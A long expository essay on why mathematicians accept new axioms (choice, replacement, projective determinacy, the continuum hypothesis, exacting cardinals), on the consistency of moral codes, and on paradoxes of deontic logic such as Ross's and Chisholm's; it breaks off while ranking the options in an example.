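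In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a respected Princeton mathematician, announced that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. He had posted only an outline of the derivation. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error in it, and Nelson withdrew the claim within days. The episode was quick and civil because everyone agreed on what would count as success. Finding the error provided no new evidence that arithmetic is consistent, since a mistake in one attempted refutation is not evidence that the next will fail.

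Nelson had doubted arithmetic for decades. He objected that induction is circular, because it is supposed to define the numbers but applies to properties that are themselves defined by reference to all numbers. Clarke-Doane also lists him among those who deny that every number has a successor. This is hard to reconcile with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013), which associates his position with Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory that lacks induction but still gives every number a successor.

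Ultrafinitists go further and doubt that very large finite numbers exist. The logician Harvey Friedman once tried to get one of them, Alexander Esenin-Volpin, to say where the numbers stop. He asked whether 2¹ was real, then 2², then 2³, and so on towards 2¹⁰⁰. Esenin-Volpin said yes each time but took longer over each answer, so he would never have reached 2¹⁰⁰. His delays were a serious reply to Friedman's question, since numbers may get harder and harder to reach without there being a sharp boundary.

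An article by Gregory Barber, recommended by Longreads, describes a 2025 conference at Columbia University where the physicist Sean Carroll spoke on whether the universe is infinite or "merely quite large". Ultrafinitists welcome such questions from physics, though Carroll thinks the burden of proof is still on them. Axioms can be consistent without describing anything physical, and whether they lead to a contradiction depends on what follows from them, whatever the size of the universe. So it isn't obvious why proof of a finite universe would make even believers in infinity wonder about the consistency of set theory, as the article suggests it might. A finite universe would, however, make it more important to ask whether any contradiction is short enough for someone to write down.

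### Consistent moral codes

If we consider only consistency, ethics compares surprisingly well with mathematics. The premises that lying is always wrong and that anything that saves a life is permissible have a tiny model, as the premises about suffering do. It is a world with a single lie, which is wrong and saves nobody, and we can inspect everything in it. ZFC has no such model, because one of its axioms states that an infinite set exists, and describing an infinite model requires a theory of infinite sets. An ethical code like this one also contains no arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. The theorem may not apply even to a theory that adds up people's welfare, since comparing the sums for a fixed number of people requires only the elementary theory of the real numbers, which Tarski showed to be complete.

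But the model proves very little, because the two premises contradict each other once we add that some lie saves a life. That lie would be both wrong and permissible. People have told such lies, for instance to hide refugees. A moral code therefore has to be consistent with the facts as well as with itself, and a single case may be enough to make it inconsistent. Law V also looked safe until Russell thought of a concept that led to a contradiction.

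One person might repair the code by giving up the premise about saving lives, and another by giving up the premise about lying. Both codes are then consistent even if some lies save lives, but they give opposite verdicts on those lies. In set theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the problem of consistency from the problem of selection, which is to find reasons for preferring one consistent theory to another of the same strength. Set theorists have both problems, while moral philosophers can often establish consistency with a few lines of description and have nearly all their trouble with selection.

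Mathematicians have reasons beyond trust to believe their axioms are consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not show that a moral philosopher who accepts premises on trust is doing nothing worse. Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic from an assumption that many people find at least as clear. "On trust" is closer to the truth for ZFC, but it is still unfair. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC's axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, though one would have been unmistakable and would have made its discoverer famous. This is evidence, though not proof, that there is none.

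The argument would fail even if mathematicians had no such evidence, because ethical disputes are not usually about consistency. People who disagree about whether lying is always wrong seldom suspect each other of contradicting themselves. If Hilbert's programme had succeeded completely, mathematicians would know that their axioms were consistent but could still ask whether they were true, and the dispute about lying would be no closer to being settled. Clarke-Doane argues that mathematical beliefs have no better claim to justification than moral ones. He bases this on how mathematicians justify their axioms, which he thinks is much like how people justify moral principles, and not on Gödel's theorem.

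## How do mathematicians come to accept a new axiom?

In March 1907 Bertrand Russell read a paper in Cambridge arguing that, in the foundations of arithmetic, we tend to believe the premises because we can see that their consequences are true. This mostly reverses the usual account, in which axioms are obvious and theorems are certain because they follow from them. People were sure that 2 + 2 = 4 long before anyone derived it from axioms of logic, and the derivation was long and started from premises less obvious than its conclusion. If it had ended in 2 + 2 = 5, everyone would have blamed the premises. Russell called this kind of reasoning induction, the method by which physicists arrive at general laws. He accepted that it makes an axiom only probable, since different premises might yield the same true consequences.

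Forty years later Kurt Gödel distinguished two kinds of support for an axiom, and set theorists still use the distinction. Intrinsic support comes from the concept the axiom describes. On the usual conception, sets form in stages. Each stage contains every possible set of things from earlier stages, and there is always a further stage. Gödel thought that certain axioms that add more stages merely spell out what this concept already contains. Extrinsic support comes from the axiom's consequences. In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gödel wrote that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it at least in the sense that physicists accept a well-established theory, even if it had no intrinsic support.

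Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, examined the axioms of ZFC one by one and found that mathematicians defend them partly on extrinsic grounds, that is, by their consequences, as they do newer candidates. Textbooks often give the impression that the ZFC axioms simply follow from the concept of a set. Even for the statement that two sets with the same elements are equal, which is close to a definition, some authors add that it makes the theory simpler and more convenient. The defence of the axiom that an infinite set exists is plainly extrinsic, since nobody can construct the real numbers from finite sets alone. Maddy regards it as a historical accident that these particular axioms appear at the front of mathematics books.

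### Replacement

The axiom of replacement, now part of ZFC, was missing from Ernst Zermelo's 1908 list. With Zermelo's axioms one can form the set N of natural numbers, the set of all subsets of N, the set of all subsets of that, and so on, but one cannot prove that there is a set containing everything in this sequence. Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem both noticed the gap around 1922, and replacement was the remedy. Under this axiom, if a rule assigns one object to each member of a set, those objects also form a set. A rule that assigns N to 0, the set of all subsets of N to 1, and so on then yields the missing set.

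The intrinsic case for replacement is mixed. Fraenkel held that a collection is safe if it is not too big, and a collection with no more members than an existing set seems to meet that condition. The axiom is harder to justify for someone who thinks of sets as forming in stages, because nothing guarantees a stage after all the stages in the sequence without assuming something like replacement for stages. The logician George Boolos gave a simpler reason for accepting the axiom: it has many desirable consequences and, apparently, no undesirable ones. Zermelo included it in his revised list of axioms in 1930.

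### Choice

The axiom of choice took much longer. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, believed that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty part has a first member. The whole numbers in their usual order are an example. The real numbers in their usual order are not, because there is no smallest positive real number. In 1904 Zermelo proved Cantor's claim for an arbitrary set M. In outline, the proof runs:

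1. From every non-empty part of M, choose one member. (Axiom of choice)
2. Call a well-ordered part of M "orderly" if each of its members is the one chosen from whatever is left of M after we take away the members before it. (Definition. Every non-empty orderly part starts with the member chosen from M itself.)
3. Of any two orderly parts, one is a beginning of the other. (At the first place where they differed, both would have to contain the same chosen member.)
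4. So all the orderly parts combine into a single one. (Inference, from line 3)
5. If this part left out some of M, we could add the member chosen from the remainder and get a longer orderly part. But it already contains every orderly part. So it leaves nothing out, and M has a well-ordering. (Inference, from lines 1, 2 and 4)

The controversy was about line 1. Russell later illustrated the difficulty with shoes and socks. Someone with infinitely many pairs of shoes can pick one from each pair by always taking the left, but there is no such rule for infinitely many pairs of socks. Under the axiom of choice, a set containing one sock from each pair exists even without a rule for choosing them.

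Three French analysts, Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue, objected to Zermelo's proof in letters exchanged with Jacques Hadamard in 1905. Borel thought Zermelo had shown only that well-ordering a set is as hard as choosing an element from each of its nonempty subsets, and he considered any argument that needs uncountably many arbitrary choices to be outside mathematics. Lebesgue thought one cannot prove that a thing exists without defining it. Baire went further and denied that being given an infinite set means being given all its subsets. Hadamard defended Zermelo by distinguishing whether something exists from whether we can describe it.

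Zermelo replied in 1908 with both kinds of support. Cantor, Richard Dedekind and others had used the principle for years without stating it, and in his view only its self-evidence could explain this. He also listed seven theorems that he believed nobody could prove without it. One is that countably many countable sets together make up a countable set. A set is countable if a list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can include every member. The proof starts by picking one of the many possible lists for each set, which takes infinitely many choices.

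Historians later found that Baire, Borel and Lebesgue had used the axiom of choice without noticing. Lebesgue's theory of measure, which extends the notion of length to complicated sets, needs it to prove that the lengths of countably many separate pieces add up to the length of the whole. The discovery was less damaging to Borel than to the others, because countably many choices are enough here and he chiefly objected to uncountably many. Zermelo's claim that unnoticed use shows a principle to be self-evident is also doubtful, because mathematicians had assumed just as casually that every property determines a set, until Russell's paradox showed that it doesn't.

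In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can split a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, using only rotations and shifts, into two balls as big as the original. The proof starts from two rotations, a and b, selected so that a sequence of these turns and their reverses brings the ball back to its original position only if each turn cancels another. Undoing the last turn of every sequence that ends in a gives all the sequences except those that end in the reverse of a, so about a quarter of the sequences become about three quarters of them.

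To apply this to the ball, we sort its points into families, putting two points in the same family if turns of this kind lead from one to the other. We then choose one starting point from each family. This step needs the axiom, because there are uncountably many families and no rule for choosing. One piece consists of the points we reach from the starting points by sequences ending in a, and a single rotation makes that piece cover what three pieces covered before. (Points on the axes of rotation need separate treatment.) The result does not contradict the rule that volumes add up, because the pieces are too scattered to have volumes.

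Anyone who found this absurd could treat it as a refutation of choice, as Borel had already done with a similar result of Felix Hausdorff's. Most mathematicians instead gave up the belief that no such decomposition exists. That belief had been plausible, but little else depended on it, while choice was becoming hard to do without. In 1930 Bartel van der Waerden published an influential algebra textbook that used the axiom freely. His Dutch colleagues persuaded him to leave it out of the second edition, in 1937, but this limited the book so much that algebraists protested. He restored the axiom and all its consequences in the third edition, in 1950.

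In 1938 Gödel showed that if the other axioms of ZFC, known as ZF, are consistent, they remain so when choice is added. Inside any model of ZF he identified the constructible sets, which form in stages, each admitting only sets that can be defined from earlier ones. The constructible sets are themselves a model of ZF. Their definitions come in a fixed order, so one can choose a member from any non-empty set by taking the one whose definition comes first. Choice is therefore true in this model. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method of enlarging a model by adding new sets to it. He used it to build a model of ZF in which choice fails, because the model contains sets so alike that no rule in the model can distinguish them. Together these results show that choice is independent of ZF, provided ZF is consistent, but by 1963 most mathematicians had already been using choice for decades.

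### Projective determinacy

The axiom of choice had some intrinsic appeal from the start, but projective determinacy had almost none, so it is the best test of whether extrinsic support can be enough. It concerns a game in which two players take turns naming natural numbers forever, producing an infinite sequence that set theorists treat as a real number. Player One wins if the sequence belongs to a set A agreed on beforehand, and otherwise Player Two wins.

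If A contains every sequence with a 7 in it, One wins by naming 7 on her first turn. If A is countable, Two can win by working down a list of its members. Her first number differs from the number in the same place in the first sequence on the list, her second differs from the number in the same place in the second sequence, and so on, so the finished sequence is not on the list. A set is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing moves that wins however the opponent plays. When a game must end after a fixed number of moves and has no draws, one player always has such a strategy. If One has none, Two can always move so that One still has none, and at the end Two must have won. This argument fails for an infinite game because the game has no end.

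In 1962 Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed the axiom that every set of real numbers is determined. It contradicts the axiom of choice, which lets us construct an undetermined set by going through all the strategies and defeating each in turn, so they meant it for a smaller universe of sets. The version that set theorists came to take seriously, projective determinacy, is the axiom that every projective set is determined. To get a projective set, we start with a closed set (one that contains all its boundary points) in a space of several dimensions, cast its shadow on a space with fewer dimensions, and take everything outside the shadow. We can repeat the last two steps any finite number of times.

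In the early twentieth century, analysts tried to prove that every projective set has a well-defined length, differs only negligibly from an open set, and either is countable or contains a perfect set, which is a closed set with no isolated points and as many members as there are real numbers. By 1917 Mikhail Suslin and Nikolai Luzin had proved all this for projections of closed sets. In 1925 Luzin predicted that nobody would ever know about the rest, and he was right about what can be proved in ZFC. In Gödel's universe of constructible sets, some fairly simple projective sets have no well-defined length. But in 1965 Robert Solovay, assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, built a model in which every projective set has all three properties.

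Projective determinacy settles the question, because it implies that every projective set is countable or contains a perfect set. The proof uses a modified game in which One writes any finite block of 0s and 1s on each turn, Two adds a single digit, and One wins if the resulting infinite sequence is in A. If One has a winning strategy, its possible outcomes form a perfect set inside A, because each of Two's choices between 0 and 1 leads to different sequences. If Two has a winning strategy, A is countable. So A has the desired property if either player has a winning strategy. The axiom also limits the strangeness of Banach and Tarski's theorem, because it implies that the pieces of such a decomposition cannot all be projective.

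Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. II*, quotes leading supporters of determinacy who denied that it had any intrinsic support. One of them, Yiannis Moschovakis, wrote that "no one claims direct intuitions" for or against such hypotheses. They defended it by its consequences, including something like a successful prediction. At each level of complexity, projective sets come in two kinds, shadows and complements of shadows, and certain useful properties hold for only one kind. One can prove in ZFC that these properties hold for complements at the first level and for shadows at the second. If all sets are constructible, the properties hold for shadows at every later level too. In a 1967 talk, John Addison mentioned that the pattern might instead keep alternating, as Gödel and most others with an opinion expected. About a month later, Addison and others found that determinacy implies this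 alternation. Maddy notes that this evidence is weakened because alternation seems the natural continuation partly because of where one starts counting levels, and some people would start elsewhere.

Supporters rely more on a connection with large cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Axioms about them extend the stages in which sets form and have no obvious link with games. But in 1970 Donald Martin proved that complements of shadows of closed sets are determined if there is a measurable cardinal, one of the older kinds of large cardinal. In 1985 he and John Steel proved determinacy up to level n + 1, assuming n cardinals of a larger kind, now called Woodin cardinals, with a measurable cardinal above them. Infinitely many Woodin cardinals are therefore enough to prove that all projective sets are determined. Hugh Woodin proved a converse, that if projective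 determinacy holds, then for every n there is an inner model, a smaller universe inside the full one, with n Woodin cardinals.

Woodin also proved what the encyclopedia calls recovery theorems for L(ℝ), a class that contains the projective sets and many more. If every set of real numbers in L(ℝ) has a well-defined length and differs only negligibly from an open set, and a further structural property holds there, then all of these sets are determined. Any rival axiom with these consequences must therefore also imply determinacy. Even strong theories that contradict one another each imply it. Two lines of research with different aims had converged, and supporters think only a true axiom would be likely to produce such agreement.

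### Is fruitfulness evidence of truth?

Solomon Feferman, Akihiro Kanamori and Saharon Shelah accept all these theorems but deny that they are reasons to believe the axiom. They think determinacy makes analysis in L(ℝ) pleasant, which is a practical reason to work with the axiom. But they think other axioms have other advantages, and that there is no fact about which axiom is correct, just as there is none about which of two notations is correct. Peter Koellner, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that physicists face a similar choice. The theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus fitted the available observations equally well, but there were good theoretical reasons to prefer Copernicus's.

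The comparison with physics is weakest on the most important point, the independence of the evidence. In physics an observation can go against a theory that everybody likes, whereas the people who judge that a consequence of determinacy "looks right" are mostly those who work with determinacy. A recovery theorem shows that the desired consequences imply the axiom, but a sceptic can doubt those consequences too, because ZFC proves them only for simple sets.

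Still, an axiom can sometimes be tested. Martin's theorem of 1970 implied that if a measurable cardinal exists, then all Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, are determined. Nobody could yet prove this in ZFC. A ZFC proof that some Borel set is undetermined would have refuted the existence of measurable cardinals. Instead, Martin proved in the mid-1970s, using ZFC alone, that all Borel sets are determined. The proof makes essential use of the axiom of replacement, so it also gave that axiom a consequence well outside pure set theory.

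The history of determinacy also provides an example for the critics. In 1979 Woodin derived projective determinacy from a series of much stronger axioms. All but the simplest of these contradict choice, by Kunen's theorem, and there is now reason to suspect that they contradict even ZF. If so, the consequences set theorists wanted came from assumptions that could not be true. Russell, who was among the first to argue that an axiom's consequences count in its favor, also came to find them insufficient. He and Alfred North Whitehead needed an "axiom of reducibility" to derive ordinary mathematics from logic, and in 1910 they defended it by its results. In 1925 Russell conceded that its justification was purely pragmatic and that nobody could be content with such an axiom.

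### The continuum hypothesis

There are extrinsic reasons both for and against the continuum hypothesis. In 1878 Cantor conjectured that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers, the continuum. Later results seemed to support him. In the 1880s he and Ivar Bendixson proved the conjecture for closed sets, and by 1916 Hausdorff had extended the result to all Borel sets. Hausdorff refused to count this as real progress, because Borel sets are a vanishingly small part of all sets of real numbers. A more serious problem was that these proofs work by finding a perfect set inside every uncountable set of the kind in question, and in 1908 Felix Bernstein had used the axiom of choice to construct an uncountable set that contains none. The method therefore could not prove the conjecture for all sets.

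The continuum hypothesis is true among Gödel's constructible sets, and Cohen used forcing to add so many real numbers to a model that the hypothesis became false there. It is therefore independent of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. Large cardinal axioms do not settle it, although they settle nearly every simpler question about sets of real numbers. Gödel insisted that the hypothesis is either true or false, and that if ZFC does not settle it, ZFC's description of the sets is incomplete.

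Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians* reports on a meeting at Harvard, around 2013, where set theorists discussed two candidates for completing the standard axioms. One grew out of Gödel's constructible universe, L, which is orderly enough for set theorists to answer almost any question about it but too small to contain measurable cardinals. They had built a series of larger models like L, each for a larger kind of cardinal, and the series seemed endless. In 2010 Woodin published a proof that if such a model could contain one "supercompact" cardinal, it would contain all the larger ones too. Nobody had built this model, which he called Ultimate L. The proposed axiom is that Ultimate L contains every set, which would make the continuum hypothesis true.

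Supporters of forcing axioms would rather have as many sets as possible. These axioms imply, roughly, that certain objects one could add by forcing already exist. The strongest of them, Martin's maximum, implies that there is exactly one infinite size between the whole numbers and the continuum, so the continuum hypothesis is false. Stevo Todorcevic, a leading specialist, admitted that only its influence on the rest of mathematics could justify it. That influence is considerable, since forcing axioms imply that many structures in ordinary mathematics have properties that make them easier to use. Justin Moore thought this should decide the matter in the axioms' favor. Woodin agreed that Martin's maximum is great for such structures, but he saw set theory as being about understanding infinity and did not see how the axiom would help with that.

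Both men accepted extrinsic support, judging the axioms by their consequences, but to agree on the axioms they also had to agree on what an axiom is for. Koellner said at the time that one side would have to be wrong, while Moore called the choice "a personal thing". Feferman thought that such questions have no bearing on everyday mathematics.

The case for forcing axioms also gained some support from convergence in 2021, when David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that a strengthened form of Martin's maximum implies an axiom Woodin had proposed earlier. Both axioms make the continuum hypothesis false, but they had looked like competitors. Determinacy has far more support of this kind, because many strong axioms imply it. Ultimate L also remains a serious proposal, and it makes the continuum hypothesis true.

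### Exacting cardinals

The Ultimate L programme also rests on expectations about large cardinals, and a new kind of large cardinal gives reason to doubt them. Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024), in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*, introduced "exacting" cardinals by weakening axioms that contradict the axiom of choice. Reinhardt's axiom, which Kunen refuted, requires a truth-preserving map defined on the whole universe. An exacting cardinal λ requires much less. For every stage of the universe beyond λ, there must be a suitable sample of that stage that includes λ and everything formed before stage λ. There must also be a truth-preserving map from the sample into the whole stage that leaves λ in place but moves something smaller. If the sample also contains a record of what the map does to the sets formed before stage λ, the cardinal is "ultraexacting".

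The results concern HOD, the hereditarily ordinal definable sets. A set is in HOD if it can be defined using only ordinals, the numbers that count the stages, and the same is true of its members, their members and so on. Woodin had proved that if there is an "extendible" cardinal, which is larger than a supercompact one, HOD is either very close to the whole universe or very far from it. His HOD conjecture is that ZFC and the existence of an extendible cardinal are enough to prove that it is close. Woodin had based his hopes for Ultimate L on the Ultimate L conjecture, and a weak form of that conjecture implies a weak form of the HOD conjecture.

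*Large cardinals beyond HOD* (Aguilera, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) then works out how strong the new axioms are. In the table, I3, I2 and I0 are older axioms in increasing order of strength, all just short of what Kunen refuted.

| Year of paper | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ZFC holds and there is an exacting cardinal | Some sets are not in HOD |
| 2024 | ZFC with I0 is consistent | ZFC with an ultraexacting cardinal is consistent |
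| 2024 | ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one | The HOD and Ultimate L conjectures are false, even in weakened forms |
| 2024 | ZF holds with a strengthened Reinhardt axiom and a supercompact cardinal high enough up | ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one |
| 2025 | No further axioms | ZFC with an ultraexacting cardinal is consistent exactly when ZFC with I0 is |
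| 2025 | ZFC with I2 is consistent | ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal and with HOD being close |

Exacting cardinals are compatible with choice but not with the claim that every set is in HOD. Set theorists had expected any large cardinal axiom compatible with the first to be compatible with the second. Ultraexacting cardinals also conflict with the earlier picture of the axioms as a ladder, on which adding a weaker axiom to a stronger one makes little difference. An ultraexacting cardinal alone is as strong as I0, but adding a measurable cardinal above it, which is a weaker axiom, lets one prove that ZFC is consistent with endlessly many cardinals of the I0 kind.

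The HOD conjecture has not been refuted, however. That would require an exacting cardinal above an extendible one to be consistent with ZFC, and the only known proof of this assumes axioms that contradict choice. Whether those axioms are consistent is disputed. Any refutation needs some assumption of this kind, because denying the conjecture means claiming that a certain theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, one can prove such a claim only from something stronger than the theory. The order of the cardinals also matters. The 2025 paper shows that if ZFC with I2 is consistent, an exacting cardinal below an extendible one does not refute the conjecture.

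According to the 2024 paper, the HOD conjecture is false if exacting cardinals are consistent with extendible cardinals below them. If they are inconsistent, two kinds of large cardinal that are each consistent with ZFC contradict each other, and set theorists will have to choose between them. Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke say their work does not count against the wider Ultimate L programme, and Woodin has suggested a revised conjecture. Projective determinacy is not at risk in either case, because any exacting cardinal has infinitely many Woodin cardinals below it and so also implies projective determinacy.

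### What persuaded mathematicians, and how long it took

Mathematicians accepted the axiom of replacement in about eight years, because it supplied sets that everyone already expected and caused no trouble. They took more than thirty to accept the axiom of choice. Zermelo had both kinds of argument for it ready by 1908, but algebraists became firm supporters only after they had come to depend on it and had seen in van der Waerden's second edition what algebra looked like without it. In 1938 Gödel proved that choice adds no new risk of contradiction, which removed another reason to hold back.

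Projective determinacy was derived from Woodin cardinals 23 years after Mycielski and Steinhaus's proposal. The derivation, its converse and the recovery theorems convinced most specialists, but determinacy is still not on the standard list of axioms. Few mathematicians outside set theory need it, so nobody has been in the position of the algebraists in 1937. The continuum hypothesis has been open for nearly 150 years, and some fruitful axioms imply it while others imply its negation. Exacting cardinals were introduced only in November 2024. The case for them so far is that several different definitions of them are equivalent, and that they fit a general principle that also yields many of the older large cardinals.

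Axioms have often come to seem obvious only after they were proposed. According to Maddy, Cantor gambled when he assumed that infinite sets exist, and people now treat an infinite stage as part of the idea of a set. She also quotes Martin on the axiom of choice, which caused an uproar in 1904. He wrote that once one stops confusing the existence of a choice with the ability to define it, the axiom appears as "one of the least problematic" axioms of set theory.

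## Do the rules of logic work for "ought"?

Set theorists disagree about axioms, but nearly all of them derive theorems with the same rules of inference. The argument about needless suffering doesn't need special rules, because "wrong" works in it like any other description. It is valid in the same way as the argument about gold toasters. But many moral arguments are about what people ought to do after they have failed in a duty, or when they don't know the facts, and logicians have disagreed for about a century over which of these arguments are valid.

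### Jørgensen's dilemma

The usual definition of validity applies only to sentences that can be true or false. The command "Shut the door" is neither, so it cannot be part of a valid argument. Yet people often seem to reason with commands. Vranas (2010) imagines a restaurant sign that forbids people to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. We see a well-dressed woman about to go in and tell her not to enter if she has no reservation. When she asks why, we reply that it follows from the sign. Philosophers call this puzzle Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who pointed it out in the 1930s.

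How much the dilemma matters for ethics depends on how much moral judgements resemble commands. Non-cognitivists face it directly because they hold that moral sentences are neither true nor false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* pairs it with the Frege–Geach problem, which concerns sentences such as "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong". Someone can say this without condemning lying. If "lying is wrong" merely expresses condemnation, a non-cognitivist has to explain what the words mean after "if", and why someone who accepts the whole sentence and condemns lying must also accept that getting your brother to lie is wrong.

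One reply is that norms can be true. The Polish logician Jerzy Kalinowski observed that people say it is true that the law prohibits slander. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, objects that they mean only that a society recognises the norm. Kalinowski did not claim that plain commands can be true.

Walter Dubislav suggested a trick for finding out what follows from a command, and Jørgensen endorsed it. We describe the world in which everyone obeys the command, draw an ordinary conclusion from the description, and turn that conclusion back into a command. "Thou shalt not kill" becomes "nobody kills anybody", which implies that Cain does not kill Abel, so Cain shall not kill Abel. Hansen notes that the same trick fails for doubts. I may doubt that a friend is staying with his sister in San Francisco without doubting that he is in San Francisco. So we need a reason to think the trick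 works for commands. It also goes wrong when we extend it to include facts. From "Go fly a kite!" and the prediction "You are going to drop dead", the extended version yields the command "Drop dead!"

Other philosophers replace truth in the definition of validity with properties that commands can have, such as being obeyed or being binding. A command is binding if there is a reason to do what it demands. Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, proposes two kinds of validity for arguments made up of commands: one requires that obeying the premises guarantees obeying the conclusion, and the other that the conclusion must be binding if the premises are.

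Hansen thinks there is no logic of commands and that we don't need one. We can reason instead about what people ought to do according to given commands, because a statement such as "according to the sign, nobody may enter without a reservation" is true or false. This makes the restaurant argument acceptable, but its conclusion is then only about what the sign requires, not about whether anyone should care.

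### The standard system

In 1926 the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. *Mally's Deontic Logic* (Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari, 2026) reports that the system implies that a thing is obligatory if and only if it is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally reluctantly accepted that obligations are always fulfilled, because this followed from premises that seemed faultless to him. Nearly all later logicians blamed the premises, as Russell said people would if a derivation of arithmetic ended in 2 + 2 = 5.

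The system that became standard grew out of work that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It has an operator O, and "Op" means that it ought to be the case that p. A thing is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. The system includes all of ordinary logic, in which "p → q" (if p then q) means only that we don't have p true and q false, so it is true whenever p is false. To this it adds two axioms and a rule:

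- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p leads to q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be. (Axiom K)
- Op → ¬O¬p. If p ought to be, then it is not the case that its opposite ought to be. (The no-conflict axiom)
- If p is a theorem, then so is Op. (The rule of necessitation)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains these in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. From the standpoint of any world, the acceptable worlds are those in which everything obligatory happens. Op is true if p is true in every acceptable world. Our world is usually not one of them, so Op does not imply p. There must always be at least one acceptable world, which makes the no-conflict axiom valid because p and its opposite cannot both be true in that world.

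The rule makes every logical truth obligatory, including that it either rains or doesn't. Logicians mostly tolerate this as a convenience, but the no-conflict axiom is a real moral commitment. Suppose a woman has carelessly promised two friends to attend their weddings, which turn out to be at the same hour in different cities. Some philosophers think she ought to keep each promise and will do wrong whichever she breaks. This is a contradiction in the standard system, which requires at least one possible world where she does everything she ought to do, because there is no possible world where she attends both weddings. Anyone who uses the system has therefore ruled out such dilemmas before stating any moral premises.

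### Ross's letter

Alf Ross, another Danish philosopher, found a problem with Dubislav's trick in 1941, and the standard system inherits it:

1. If you post the letter, then you post it or burn it. (Theorem of ordinary logic)
2. It ought to be that if you post the letter, you post it or burn it. (Rule of necessitation)
3. So if you ought to post the letter, you ought to post it or burn it. (Axiom K)

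This is trivial in terms of worlds, because if you post the letter in every acceptable world, you also post it or burn it in every one. Burning it would fulfil the weaker duty but not the original one, which is still in force. A defender of the system can therefore say that line 3 is odd but harmless.

But we normally use duties of the form "do this or that" in ways that line 3 does not allow. Hansen discusses an officer ordered to travel from London to Edinburgh via Coldstream or Berwick. She may choose her route, and if the road through Coldstream is closed, she should go via Berwick. Now suppose a postal strike prevents you from posting the letter. If you ought to post it or burn it, it seems that you should burn it. You could equally have derived that you ought to post the letter or go to the zoo, and then it would seem that you should go to the zoo.

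The officer is entitled to reason this way because someone actually gave her the order with the "or" in it. Hansen thinks the paradox shows that we have to distinguish the commands people give from those we derive from them. Mathematicians don't need this distinction, because once they have proved a theorem, they can use it in later proofs without remembering what they derived it from. Much of the value of a library such as Mathlib depends on this.

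One could instead adopt a stricter logic in which "p or q" does not follow from p. But Ross's paper also contains the pattern behind another puzzle. A parent whose neighbours have complained about noise tells a child to close the window and play the piano. The standard system implies that the child ought to play the piano. The puzzle is whether a child who plays with the window open has done part of what he ought to do. Stricter logics usually don't solve it, because they still let us infer one half of an "and" from the whole.

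### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a more damaging problem. Consider a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

This situation is ordinary. The four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A formalisation should preserve both features, but no formalisation in the standard system does.

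Let g mean that Jones goes and t that he tells them. The most literal formalisation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. By axiom K, the first two give Ot, so he ought to tell them. By modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer q from p and "if p then q", the other two give O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. Ot and O¬t together contradict the no-conflict axiom.

The literal version puts O in different places in sentences 2 and 3, so we might try writing both the same way. If we write sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is true in all of them because its first half is false. "If he doesn't go, he does tell them" is true in all of them for the same reason, so the formula doesn't express that he should keep quiet. If we write sentence 2 as g → Ot, it follows from sentence 4, because g is false. The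 fact that Jones stays at home would then also prove that if he goes, he ought to burn down his neighbours' house.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The sentences contradict each other |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both follow |

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that applies only when someone has violated another one. Such obligations are common and include duties to apologise or pay compensation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a version about promises and warns that different versions may need different solutions.

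In James Forrester's 1984 version, Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her, so by modus ponens, he ought to kill her gently. He can't kill her gently without killing her, so by the same steps as in Ross's paradox, he ought to kill her, which contradicts the first premise. Giving up the rule of necessitation would block this argument and Ross's, but not Chisholm's, which doesn't use that rule.

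### Repairs and what they cost

Almost all logicians now agree that the standard system cannot express sentence 3. The best-known repair is dyadic deontic logic, which treats obligations as relative to circumstances. Its operator takes two sentences, and O(q|p) means that q ought to be the case given p. In Bengt Hansson's early version, from 1969, O(q|p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. An unconditional duty is one that is fulfilled in all the best worlds overall.

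To see that this removes the contradiction, we can rank Jones's options:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He stays at home and says nothing.
3. He goes without telling them.
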